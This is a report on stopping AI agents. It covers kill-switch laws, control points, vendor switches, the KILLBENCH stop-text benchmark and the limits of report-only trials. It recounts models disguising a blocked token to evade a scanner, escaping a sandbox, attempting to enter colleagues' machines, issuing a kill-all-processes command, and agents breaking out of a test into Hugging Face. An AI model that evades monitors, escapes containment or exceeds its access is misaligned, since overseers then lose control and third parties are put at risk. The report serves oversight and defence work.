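| China, 2026 measures on human-like AI | Providers must limit or stop a service when they discover a major security threat |
| California AI Transparency Act | Providers must revoke a customer's licence if the customer disables the labelling of AI content |

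Only the first three provide a way to stop a system while it is running. The others suspend a service, end a violation or withdraw permission to use the system. Perez also notes that the United Kingdom had no binding AI statute as of July 2026. In their own safety frameworks, the large developers promise to delay or withhold a model under certain conditions, but they don't commit to building in a way to interrupt one already in use.

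Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a live stop from the first day, because it calls for a stop button, and a switch that could only report would not comply. The provider must build the button and explain the oversight measures in the instructions. The deploying company appoints the overseers who have the right to press it, and no public authority can do so. Separately, the European Commission can make the provider of a general-purpose model restrict or withdraw the model, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

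Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. When Article 14 applies, it will require a working stop button, but it won't require every automatic rule to be live.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

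The most ambitious American proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes it as a measure for the most powerful systems, those that can cause catastrophic harm. The printed draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, so the incident didn't prompt the drafting, though it did give the bill publicity. By early October the bill had gone no further than a House subcommittee.

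The bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system developed using more than $100 million worth of computing power. The refund company would be exempt, but the supplier of its model might not be. Covered companies would have to keep the ability to stop the model from producing output, end all user access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The government would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system.

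The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these actions, in proportion to the danger, but only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind is unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Other kinds involve no damage, such as interference with a shutdown order or the system concealing its actions from a monitor, so the Secretary could issue an order before anyone was hurt.

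Under the bill, events during structured testing don't count as covered incidents. This exclusion could have mattered in the Hugging Face case, which began in a test and then spread beyond it. The bill defines one form of testing, red-teaming, as taking place in a controlled environment. The government could therefore argue that the exclusion ended when the agents left that environment, while the company could argue that the whole episode was part of a test.

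A company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, during which the order would stay in force. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail, and the company could also go to a federal appeals court. Fines could reach $2 million a day for failing to keep a working switch and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The higher fine is about fifteen times the daily revenue of the smallest company covered.

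The company would carry out the government's order itself, and officials would get no direct access to its servers, as Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls it "very unlikely" that the government could use the law immediately to deal with a cyber intrusion.

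Thierer is probably right about the orders. The Secretary would have to consult another department and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing one. In July, nobody outside OpenAI would have known which company to send it to until OpenAI identified the agents as its own. But the duty to maintain a switch doesn't depend on an order, and a company could use its switch as soon as it noticed a problem. Thierer also warns that companies would meet the legal minimum and stop there, creating "a sort of false baseline of safety". That may happen, but the developers' frameworks don't currently commit them to having such a switch, so even a minimum would be an improvement.

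### California and the White House

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut down the model, its training and any versions of it under their control. Perez describes a narrower California bill, the PAUSE Act, which also didn't become law. If a user expressed a crisis twice within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop responding until a human moderator had reviewed the case.

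Newsom returned to the idea in an executive order he signed on 18 September 2026. The order asks state agencies to say by 16 November whether a switch is feasible but does not require one, according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026). Some headlines nevertheless called it a mandate. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the recommendations could lead to a special session of the legislature. Five days after signing the order, Newsom named the experts who would help carry it out (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026).

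The order goes beyond the federal bill on checking the switch. *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (Random Lengths News, 2026) lists a proposal for an independent organisation to keep verifying that the switch works. The federal bill provides for a check after the government has ordered a shutdown, when a faulty switch would already have failed.

President Trump opposes new restrictions on AI companies. NDTV Profit's *Reining In Silicon Valley?* (2026) reports his view that the government already has "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over them, and that more guardrails could cause the United States to lose its lead over China. He was responding to calls to slow AI development and didn't address kill switches in particular. A switch that a company uses only in an emergency would slow development much less than a general limit on new models, so his argument about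 China is weaker against it.

His claim about existing powers has some support. In June 2026, as Perez recounts, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including American customers the order didn't cover, and full access didn't return until 1 July. The government had stopped an AI system without a kill switch law, but it had published neither the directive nor a legal basis for it.

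## The case against relying on one switch

The switch Anthropic used in June worked, but it was too coarse for an order that covered only foreign nationals. Perez thinks the phrase "kill switch" misleads people because it makes stopping a system look like one mechanical act. An AI agent has no single point where it can be shut off. The refund company may rent its model from one firm and its servers from another, hold accounts with a bank and an email service, and connect them over a network it doesn't own. Each owner can stop its own part, but the rest may keep running.

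Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, argues in the Arizona Daily Star's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that the only guaranteed kill switch would be to shut down the whole internet. He compares the model to an actor and the harness to the stage and script. If OpenAI cuts off a harness, the harness can switch to Anthropic's model, then to one in a private cloud, then to a Chinese one. A harness may be only 20 or 30 lines of code and can run anywhere, often on several computers.

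He is right that cutting off a model may not stop an agent. Many companies set up a second model so that an outage at one supplier doesn't interrupt their service. If the refund company has done this and its supplier cuts it off, the bad refunds will continue a few seconds later on the other model.

But the conclusion about the internet holds only for an agent that nobody can locate, or one that has copied itself. Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, gives the example of an AI that spreads a computer worm, where defenders would have to stop every copy, device by device (interviewed in NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?*). The refund agent is much easier to stop. Its harness runs on servers the company knows about, and it can pay only with the company's key to the payment system, even if its model is replaced.

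Other experts make the same distinction. In the same Arizona Daily Star article, Michael Vermeer of RAND, a research organisation, says that a stop for one building or data centre "could be trivially easy". Hussein Abbass of the University of New South Wales thinks an emergency shutdown is possible in theory and in practice when one operator controls the whole system, but much harder once the AI has permission to act on other people's software and machines. The critics have therefore shown that an operator needs several stops, and more as the agent's permissions spread, but not that an operator can't stop its own agent.

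### Perez's four kinds of stop

Perez compares AI agents with three older technologies. The escalator is the simplest because anyone can see the danger and press the stop button, but somebody still has to decide how visible the button should be. Washington's transit authority feared pranks and didn't publicise its stop buttons until an escalator strangled a rider whose clothing had caught in it. Boston's authority ran a publicity campaign after a fatal escalator accident in February 2026. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes.

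In a process plant, such as a refinery, a sudden stop can cause the accident it was meant to prevent. The plant holds hot material under pressure, so trained operators and automatic valves have to shut it down in a set order. The person who notices the danger may also lack the authority to stop the plant. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and the operator in charge of the unit order one.

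On a railway, an emergency stop also requires coordination. A passenger can pull the alarm, but the driver has to respond, and controllers have to deal with the trains behind.

AI agents can present all these difficulties at once. The developer, the deploying company and the infrastructure owner can each stop part of an agent, but Perez finds that none of them can stop all of it. Unlike a train, an agent may also resist being stopped.

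The refund agent is closer to the refinery than to this last case, because one company holds most of the controls. The main problem is the order of the steps. The company should block new payments first, then finish or reverse refunds in progress, clear any payments scheduled for later, and only then cancel the keys. If the agent hands work to a supplier's agent, the two companies also have to coordinate, as a railway does.

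Anyone may stop an escalator, but an agent's shutdown switch has to verify who is using it. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave away its administrator's rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

### Where an operator can cut an agent off

In November 2026, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *AI Kill Switches*, a guide to these choices for policymakers (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026). It describes several levels at which somebody can intervene, from hardware to software and communications. Each level has an owner, meaning whoever has technical control of the switch. This may not be the firm that developed the technology. At each level, the owner can take narrow or broad action, such as blocking one network address or disconnecting many.

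The table applies this approach to the refund agent. The speeds are rough estimates that start when somebody has decided to act.

| Where the stop acts | Who holds the control | How fast it acts | What else it stops | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tool call | The company, at its gateway | Before the call takes effect | Nothing | The agent, which can try another call |
| Session | The company, or the vendor of its agent platform | Seconds | The rest of that customer's request | Other sessions, and payments already sent |
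| Credentials | Whoever issues the key, such as the company or its bank | Seconds, or when the key expires if the bank doesn't check for cancelled keys | Every program that shares the key | The agent, and any other keys it holds |
| Agent process | Whoever runs the server | Seconds | Every session in that process | Scheduled jobs, copies on other machines, and automatic restarts |
| Model access | The model's supplier, or the company if it routes requests through its own proxy | At the agent's next request to the model | Every agent on the same account, if the supplier cuts the account | The harness and its keys, perhaps with another model |
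| Network | The company, its cloud host or its internet provider | Seconds to minutes | Other services on the same connection | Local programs, outside copies, and instructions already delivered |
| Chips | The data centre's operator, or a licensing body under some proposals | Seconds for the operator; otherwise when the licence runs out | Other work on the same chips | Copies on other chips |
| Data centre | The data centre's operator | Minutes or longer, because backup power has to go off too | Every customer in the building | Copies in other data centres, and instructions already delivered |

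For refunds, the credentials row is probably the most useful, because cancelling the payment key prevents new payments whichever model or server the agent uses. Each agent needs its own key, because if twenty agents share one, the company has to stop all twenty or none. Jim Sherlock of the security firm ProCircular, quoted in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, recommends giving each agent its own identity, separate from that of the person who launched it, with credentials that expire. A key that expires after fifteen minutes also limits an agent that everyone has forgotten about.

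Killing an agent's process is the most obvious way to stop it, but actions it has already started may continue. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* notes that if an agent has sent a payment instruction to another system, stopping the agent may not cancel the instruction. Staff then have to find out whether the payment is pending or complete, and whether the bank can still stop it. The article also describes August guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which says emergency controls may need to restrict the network and cut agents' links to the infrastructure running their models, as well as stop the agents' processes.

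Those stops are easier to use if the company prepares for them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC recommends denying network connections by default and running agents separately from the service that hosts the model. DIGIT reports that the NCSC also grades network restrictions on four levels, from unrestricted access at the lowest to no outside connection and a locally hosted model at the highest. A company at the highest level can cut off access to the model in an emergency without a supplier's help, but an agent with no outside connection couldn't send a refund to a bank.

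The hardware levels are of little use to the refund company. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that would run only with a valid licence, so withholding the licence would stop any system running on them. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that versions of the technology exist but would need to be made harder to bypass, and that countries would have to coordinate to put it in all advanced chips. An operator can already cut the power to a data centre, but Papernot expects this to become harder to justify as more institutions rely on AI, because their legitimate work would stop too.

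Feldgoise and colleagues suggest four questions to answer before ordering a stop: where the incident comes from, how to halt it with the least disruption, who owns that control and how to reach them, and how to verify the result. For a run of bad refunds, the answers might be that one agent is the source, disabling its payment key would halt the refunds, the payments team owns the key and can be reached on its duty phone, and a failed test payment would confirm the stop. If an agent has escaped without its deployer noticing, they expect responders to need both broader stops and more coordination.

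Looking for the least disruptive stop makes sense when there is time. If an agent is deleting customer records, the company should cut the agent off broadly first and restore its harmless functions afterwards. The company should also establish who the owners are before any incident, so that nobody has to look for the duty phone number during one.

### Different modes for different actions

Once a company has several stops, it doesn't have to run them all in the same mode. It can block bad payments from the first day while it is still testing its rules on what the agent writes. The refund company might choose these settings:

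| What the agent does | Mode | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up an order | Observe-only | A lookup changes nothing, and the log helps later investigations |
| Writes to a customer | Report-only | The rules for text are untested, and most bad wording can be corrected |
| Pays a refund above a fixed cap | Live block | The rule is exact, and the money may not come back |
| Deletes customer records | Hold for approval | Deletions are rare, and a mistake could be permanent |
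| Runs again and again on one record | Live stop of whatever is triggering it | The fault is easy to measure, and the stop affects little else |

The last row is based on a commercial product. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) describes a feature that detects when a trigger repeatedly starts an agent on the same records. It sends alerts and can disable the trigger after the repetitions pass a threshold. The feature is much more limited than its name suggests, and is meant to save customers money.

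Controls set to different modes can interfere with each other. Suppose the gateway blocks a 900-dollar refund, but the agent has already told the customer that the money is on its way. The text rule detects the false promise but doesn't block it, because the rule is in report-only mode. The company could avoid this by making one text rule live before the others, so that the agent can announce a refund only after the payment system confirms it.

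A report-only monitor can also end up affecting live sessions by accident. For example, the company might require approval for any refund in a session where the text monitor flags possible manipulation of the agent by the customer. This is a sensible use of the monitor, but its false alarms now delay refunds to honest customers. The company should then test the monitor as a live control, even though it is still set to report-only.

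### MuleSoft's and CrowdStrike's switches

MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, markets its Agent Kill Switch as an alternative to shutting down the whole platform that runs a company's agents. MuleSoft says an operator can stop one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, everything under one customer's account. In an earlier announcement, it described a soft stop, which lets current work finish, and a hard stop, which cuts traffic at once. It also said the product revokes the agent's tokens so that the stop holds "even if the agent tries to evade it." A "Restore" command returns the agent to its earlier state, and a tamper-evident record shows who intervened.

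MuleSoft's instructions, *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, describe two policies that a customer attaches to a model proxy, the gateway between agents and a model. One flags suspicious behaviour. The other, the kill switch policy, blocks an agent after a person has reviewed the flags and chosen to quarantine it. MuleSoft advertises that no proxy in the system will route a quarantined agent's traffic. According to the instructions, however, the block covers only proxies to which the customer has added the kill switch policy, and the feature works only on gateways that customers manage themselves.

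The stop also depends on both policies reading the agent's identity from the same field of its access token. Otherwise, the detector may flag one identity while the switch checks for another. "Restore" can bring back the agent's earlier state, but it can't recover a refund that the agent paid before the quarantine.

CrowdStrike announced its AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026 as part of Falcon Guardian, its system for monitoring agents. The switch is meant to stop an agent on the machine where it runs, using security software that customers already install there, whereas MuleSoft's documented block restricts access to models. CrowdStrike's switch can also block the agent from relaunching, but only on a chosen machine or group of machines, so a copy could still run on a machine outside that group or one that CrowdStrike's software doesn't cover.

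George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, exaggerated when he said that companies building agents "never had the off button, and now they do", quoted in The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents*. ServiceNow had documented its narrower switch by June, and TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* lists several rival products. One of them, from Trust3 AI, can trigger automatically when an agent's security score falls too low.

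Ariel Parnes of the security firm Mitiga told Cybernews that stopping an agent is easy and the hard part is "knowing which one to stop, in time, and proving afterward what it did." This applies to both products, since a person has to choose the target, and it is why an operator may need a broad stop as well as a narrow one. Suppose the refund company runs twenty agents that share about 140 requests an hour, and one of them is faulty. If staff know which one, they can quarantine it and interrupt about seven requests an hour. Otherwise, they have to either stop all twenty or let the bad refunds continue while they investigate. A company that can't tell its agents apart in effect has only the broad stop, even if its product offers four sizes of stop.

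### Stopping an agent that somebody else runs

All these controls require some access to the agent or to what it depends on. A website operator has no such access when a stranger's agent visits, but the agent does read the site's pages. Lee, Kim and Park (2025), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, test whether text on a page can make a harmful agent stop. Attackers already use page text for prompt injection, hiding instructions in it that redirect an agent towards harm.

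The KILLBENCH benchmark has 550 harmful requests in eight categories, including harassment, collecting personal data and scanning websites for weaknesses. It also has 250 legitimate tasks, to test whether the stop text halts harmless agents as well. The agents run on GPT-5.2, Grok-4.3 and two open models, and come in three versions: an ordinary one, one that also sees images, and one whose operator has told it in advance to ignore stop signals on web pages. A fourth kind of agent uses a model whose safety training has been removed.

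Lee and colleagues place the stopping text on the second page each agent visits, then record whether the agent refuses before seeing the text, stops as soon as it reads it, stops after doing part of the task, or never stops. The main score is the share of agents that stop at once, leaving out those that had already refused. If 40 of 100 agents refuse on their own, 45 stop on reading the text, 5 stop partway and 10 carry on, the score is 45 out of the 60 that read the text, or 75 per cent.

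A text that stopped every visitor would get a perfect score but make the site useless to legitimate agents. KILLBENCH therefore also divides the drop in success on legitimate tasks by the share of all harmful runs that stop immediately. In the same example, if the text cuts success on legitimate tasks from 60 to 33 per cent, the result is 27 divided by 45, or a loss of 0.6 percentage points for each percentage point of harmful runs stopped immediately.

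The benchmark compares four types of text: a planted command, a string of characters that a program has optimised against one model, a legal warning, and a text that a search program has tuned to lead the model to judge for itself that the task is illegitimate. None is a reliable switch. Lee and colleagues find that stopping is probabilistic and depends heavily on which model the agent uses, and that every text they tried also disrupts legitimate agents. The planted command stops legitimate agents as readily as harmful ones. The optimised string transfers poorly to other models.

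Results will probably be worse on real websites, because the test ensures that every agent that hasn't already refused sees the text. On a real site, an agent might skip the page, or its software might remove the text before the model reads it. A site could avoid affecting legitimate visitors by putting the text only on decoy pages that they have no reason to open, but KILLBENCH doesn't test whether harmful agents would open those pages.

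Obeying stop messages on web pages also conflicts with ordinary security. Any website can interrupt an agent that obeys them, so a careful operator will train or instruct its agent to ignore them. The better the operator does this, the less likely a stop message is to work if the agent later does something harmful.

Refusing the connection or cancelling the visitor's account is more dependable for a site's owner, because neither needs the agent to cooperate. Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security similarly advises companies in IT Brew to control the agents they run and to keep other people's agents out with familiar defences, such as attack detection. Hugging Face's defences protected its own systems in July, but only OpenAI could shut down the agents.

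## Whether a report-only record predicts live behaviour

An operator who makes a rule live after a clean report-only trial assumes that the trial log predicts how the rule will treat next month's traffic. The log is a fairly reliable guide to false stops, but a poor guide to missed stops and to what an agent or customer does after a refusal.

### Base rates and false alarms

Nearly all runs are harmless, so a report-only log quickly collects examples of what a rule would wrongly stop. Suppose the refund company's monitor catches 90 per cent of harmful runs and flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. In a month it raises 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Chance would rarely move the number of false alarms by more than about 60, so if the traffic stays the same, the company has a good forecast of how many harmless runs the live rule would block.

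It also learns how rarely an alarm is right. Let *h* be the share of runs that are harmful, *r* the share of harmful runs that the monitor catches, and *f* the share of harmless runs that it flags. The precision is then

*rh* / (*rh* + *f*(1 − *h*)).

| Harmless runs flagged | True alarms a month | False alarms a month | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | About 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 9 | About 100 | 8% |
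| 0.01% | 9 | About 10 | 47% |

Catching more of the bad refunds barely raises precision. If the monitor in the first row caught all ten, its precision would rise only to 1 per cent. Harmless runs outnumber harmful ones by 10,000 to one, so precision depends almost entirely on *f*.

A monitor's flag rate also depends on whether it is counted per call or per run. A monitor that wrongly flags 0.4 per cent of tool calls will flag about 10 per cent of harmless runs if each run makes 25 calls and the errors are independent. Anthropic reports that since mid-May about 10 per cent of sessions at Gusto, which uses auto mode, have included at least one denial, although some of those denials were presumably justified.

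The log is much less informative about missed stops. If the monitor flags nine of the month's ten bad refunds, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 55 to nearly 100 per cent. Even that estimate requires somebody to find the refund the monitor didn't flag.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that its test included only 52 overeager actions because each one required the model to try something dangerous in a real session and a person to capture and label it. Anthropic drew them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore omits overeager actions that nobody noticed. Those may also be harder for a classifier to detect, so the measured miss rate of 17 per cent could be too low.

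### How much a quiet trial proves

The rule of three comes from a short calculation. If an event has probability *p* in each run, the chance that *n* independent runs contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the largest *p* that is still plausible after a trial with no events. Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* for small *p*, *np* is about 3 and *p* is about 3/*n*.

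The same formula gives the chance that a trial contains no harm. If bad refunds occur at a rate of one in 10,000 runs, a trial of 10,000 runs, which takes the company about three days, has a 37 per cent chance of containing none. With 30,000 runs, the chance falls to 5 per cent. For a harm that occurs once in a million runs, such as the deletion of a customer table, a month-long trial has a 90 per cent chance of containing none, and the company would need two and a half years of traffic to reduce that to 5 per cent.

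The harm a rule is meant to stop may therefore never occur during its trial. A month without decision flips would then show only that the rule does not change decisions about ordinary customers.

Real runs aren't independent either. A fraudster who finds a phrase that works may send forty requests in an afternoon and then none for weeks. Honest requests also arrive in groups, for example after a faulty product goes out. If 6,000 refunds come in groups of twenty near-identical cases, they carry about as much information as 300 independent ones, so the upper limit after a clean trial rises from 0.05 per cent to 1 per cent.

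### What agents do after a block

A report-only run and a live run are the same up to the first flagged action. After that, the log describes a run that would not have happened with the rules live. Suppose the refund agent pays 900 dollars, tells the customer the money is on its way and closes the case, and the trial rules flag both the payment and the message. With the payment rule live, the agent would have received a refusal and perhaps never written the message. It might also have offered store credit or tried two smaller payments, but the report-only log has no record of how it would have responded to a refusal.

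OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a run in which a live block changed what the model did next. While working on an assigned problem, a model built for very long tasks tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the evaluation's servers. A scanner blocked the attempt because it contained an authentication token. The model then split the token into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them when the program ran, so the complete token never appeared in its code. A report-only scanner would have logged one match and let the first attempt through. The operator could have concluded from that record that the scanner detects such attempts, even though blocking the first one in live use led the model to hide the next.

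A false stop can lead to a harmful action that did not occur in the trial. In one case at Anthropic, a coding agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the second attempt. Nobody had blocked the first upload, but an agent may respond to a refusal much as it does to a technical failure. A rule that wrongly refuses safe uploads could therefore lead an agent to attempt riskier ones.

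A block is often less disruptive than the log would suggest, because the agent can try another approach. Auto mode returns each denial to the agent with an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. After three denials in a row or twenty in a session, it stops the model and escalates to a person. Anthropic says that a false stop usually leads to just one retry. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, reports that in early data most blocked agents continued in a safer and narrower way, and about 7 per cent of chats in its automatic mode interrupted the user at least once. Both companies are describing their own products, and a coding agent usually has more harmless alternatives than an agent that must either pay a refund or refuse it.

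The same report-only trial is consistent with a wide range of live outcomes. Suppose the log contains 1,000 falsely flagged runs. If four out of five blocked agents found an acceptable alternative, 200 customers would notice. If every blocked agent retried three times with the same amount, the gateway would record 4,000 blocks.

A change of model can also invalidate a trial. According to OpenAI, its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, while the new one often kept trying. It once spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, so it could post results on a public site. A company that replaces the model behind its refund agent should therefore repeat at least part of the trial, even if the rule hasn't changed.

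People also adapt. Once the 500-dollar cap is live, fraudsters will learn to ask for 499 dollars. They have no reason to do this during a report-only trial, because every request goes through.

### Rules that go live together

A trial can also mislead an operator about how new rules will work together, because AWS tests each trial policy without the others. Suppose the refund company has no policy that permits refunds by gift card, so the engine denies them. The company tries out one policy that would permit them and another that would forbid any payment above 500 dollars. For a gift-card refund of 900 dollars, the log records a flip from denial to permission for the first policy. It records no flip for the second, because the engine already denies the refund. An operator reading the log might expect the refund to go through after promotion, but if the company promotes both policies, the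 engine will still deny it.

Agents' reactions to one rule can trigger another. Once enforced, the cap may lead agents to split large refunds into smaller payments, which would trigger a second trial rule that limits the number of payments in a session. While both rules only report, agents have no reason to split refunds, so the second rule looks harmless.

It would be safer to promote one rule at a time. Since AgentCore always takes the active policies into account, the remaining trial rules would then be tested on traffic that the first live rule had already changed. The company would need to wait a few days between promotions, and longer if the rules concern rare requests.

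### Silent trials of medical AI

Hospitals have run the closest equivalent to a report-only trial, called a silent trial. A model makes predictions about current patients, but the clinicians treating them don't see the predictions. Researchers later compare the predictions with what happened to the patients.

Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) summarises a review of such trials, which found that researchers conduct them in very different ways and have no formal guidelines. Some trials used measures with no clinical value. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, asked more broadly how researchers evaluate medical AI once they have built it. Their search up to February 2026 found only 18 studies that met their criteria, and little direct evidence from live use.

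Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) give a clear example in *The silent trial*. Their model uses ultrasound images to predict which infants' swollen kidneys have an obstruction that will need surgery. They developed it on images of 1,643 kidneys, holding back a random fifth for testing. From August to December 2020, they ran it silently on 523 more kidneys at the same hospital.

The researchers measured the model's AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen obstructed kidney a higher score than a randomly chosen unobstructed one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Sensitivity is the share of obstructed kidneys that the model flags, and specificity is the share of unobstructed kidneys that it does not flag.

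| Stage | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test during development | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Same patients, after correcting the image format | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent trial, after retraining | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

In the first silent trial, the model flagged every kidney. The new patients were younger, and more of the obstructions were on the right side, but adjusting for age and side made almost no difference. The main cause was the file format. The development images were processed JPEGs, while the new ones were PNGs. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs before giving them to the model, most of its performance returned.

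This is good evidence for starting in report-only mode, because the silent trial revealed a fault that the development test had missed, without affecting anybody's treatment. The second silent trial, on 711 kidneys, also shows that one summary figure can mislead. The AUROC was slightly better than in development, but the model wrongly flagged 46 per cent of the unobstructed kidneys, up from 31 per cent. Operators should therefore judge a trial by the model's errors at the threshold they intend to use.

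Newer systems show smaller drops. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of cooperating language-model agents that read clinical notes for side effects of cancer immunotherapy. On 263 notes that experts had labelled, the system detected current side effects with an F1 score of 0.92 (F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1). In a silent run on 884 new notes from May to July 2025, it scored 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones. The two tests aren't strictly comparable, because the later scores also cover the severity, cause and certainty of each event. Gallifant and colleagues attribute the decline to changes in the patients and in how clinicians wrote their notes.

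A silent trial can predict a model's accuracy reasonably well and still not show whether acting on the predictions will help. In *From prediction to practice*, McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce missed MRI appointments at the University Hospital of Zurich. Their model's AUROC fell from 0.65 in development to 0.61 in a 13-month silent run on 5,882 appointments, partly because its most useful predictor, a blank "reason for appointment" field, became less common.

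The hospital then used the model live for nine months in 2023. Staff phoned some of the patients the model rated high-risk and left others as a control group. Of the 274 patients in the call group, 21.9 per cent missed their appointments, compared with 22.0 per cent of the 460 controls. There was no sign of an improvement, though the groups were too small to rule out one of up to about six percentage points. Patients who answered the phone attended more often than those who didn't, but they may have been more reliable anyway.

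The refund company can be surer of its control's direct effect, because a working gateway will certainly stop the payment it blocks, while a reminder call may not change what a patient does. The comparison still applies to everything the company hopes will follow, such as the agent handling the case properly or the fraudster giving up. The company is also worse off in that fraudsters try to evade the model, which isn't a problem when a model makes predictions about kidneys.

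Even an accurate record becomes outdated. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation and found that none kept the performance it had shown in validation. Calibration, the match between predicted and actual risks, usually deteriorated first, so that a predicted risk of 20 per cent no longer meant that about one patient in five was affected. The decline was more strongly associated with changes in the hospital's data and procedures than with changes in the patients. Missing or late data often gave an early warning, before staff knew the patients' outcomes. Four anonymous systems in one organisation can't establish how common this is, but the refund company can still set an alarm for order records that arrive late or with empty fields, without waiting for fraud reports.

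### Replaying known bad runs

An operator that already has examples of harm can test a new rule on them immediately. The simplest test is to run the rule over the old logs. This shows whether the rule would have fired, but it has the same weakness as a report-only trial, because the agent in the log can't react to a block. A better test recreates the original situation and lets the agent run again with the rule live.

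In 2026, after incidents with its long-running model, OpenAI paused internal access, retrained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. It then put the model back into a small set of environments where it had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low-severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported no serious circumvention.

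OpenAI gives no counts, so outsiders can't calculate a catch rate. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine, which did nothing only because it timed out. In another, the model explored its user's machines and tried unsuccessfully to enter other employees' machines. An operator that grades its own misses should decide in advance what counts as severe and grade each action by what it could have done.

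OpenAI notes that the model may also not repeat the bad action in a replay, because its behaviour is partly random and the reconstruction is imperfect. So if nothing goes wrong in a replay, the agent may simply have behaved well this time, leaving the switch untested. Running the replay several times helps. If the agent repeats the bad action in 40 per cent of replays, ten replays have a better than 99 per cent chance of including it at least once. The company should count only the replays in which the agent tried the action, and work out what share of those the switch stopped.

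Replays cover only harm that somebody has already found. The company may also have written its new rule with those cases in mind, which makes a good score less impressive. It could withhold a few incidents from the people writing the rule and use them only for the test.

### Planting test cases

An operator with too few real examples can create some. The result depends heavily on which examples it creates, as the tests of Anthropic's auto mode show.

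| Test cases | Number | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Real overeager actions | 52 | 17% |
| Invented attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands planted in a user study | 1,053 | 11% |
| Attacks by an outside team, before and after improvements | Not published | 12%, then 7% |

The rows can't be used to rank versions of the classifier, because it changed between some of these tests and the tests cover different dangers. But the real cases had the highest miss rate, even though the outside team had designed its attacks to find weaknesses. Anthropic gives a likely reason. In most of the real misses that it examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Invented attacks rarely include this kind of ambiguous consent. The refund company should therefore plant some requests that look almost legitimate,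 such as one in which a supervisor has approved a refund for a different order.

It also helps if somebody else writes the test cases. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The classifier now caught about half of those it had previously missed, but it missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught. Without the second set, Anthropic could not have known whether it had fixed only the attacks it knew about. Anthropic warns that 7 per cent is not the miss rate on real traffic.

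In the user study, a research firm replaced the text of one permission request with a dangerous command, which never ran whatever the tester decided. The refund company could similarly show its monitor an invented payment request without sending it to the bank. That would test the monitor but not how the agent reacts to being refused. Testing that requires giving the agent a real refusal, preferably in a copy of the system that it can't distinguish from the live one.

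### Going live for a share of the traffic

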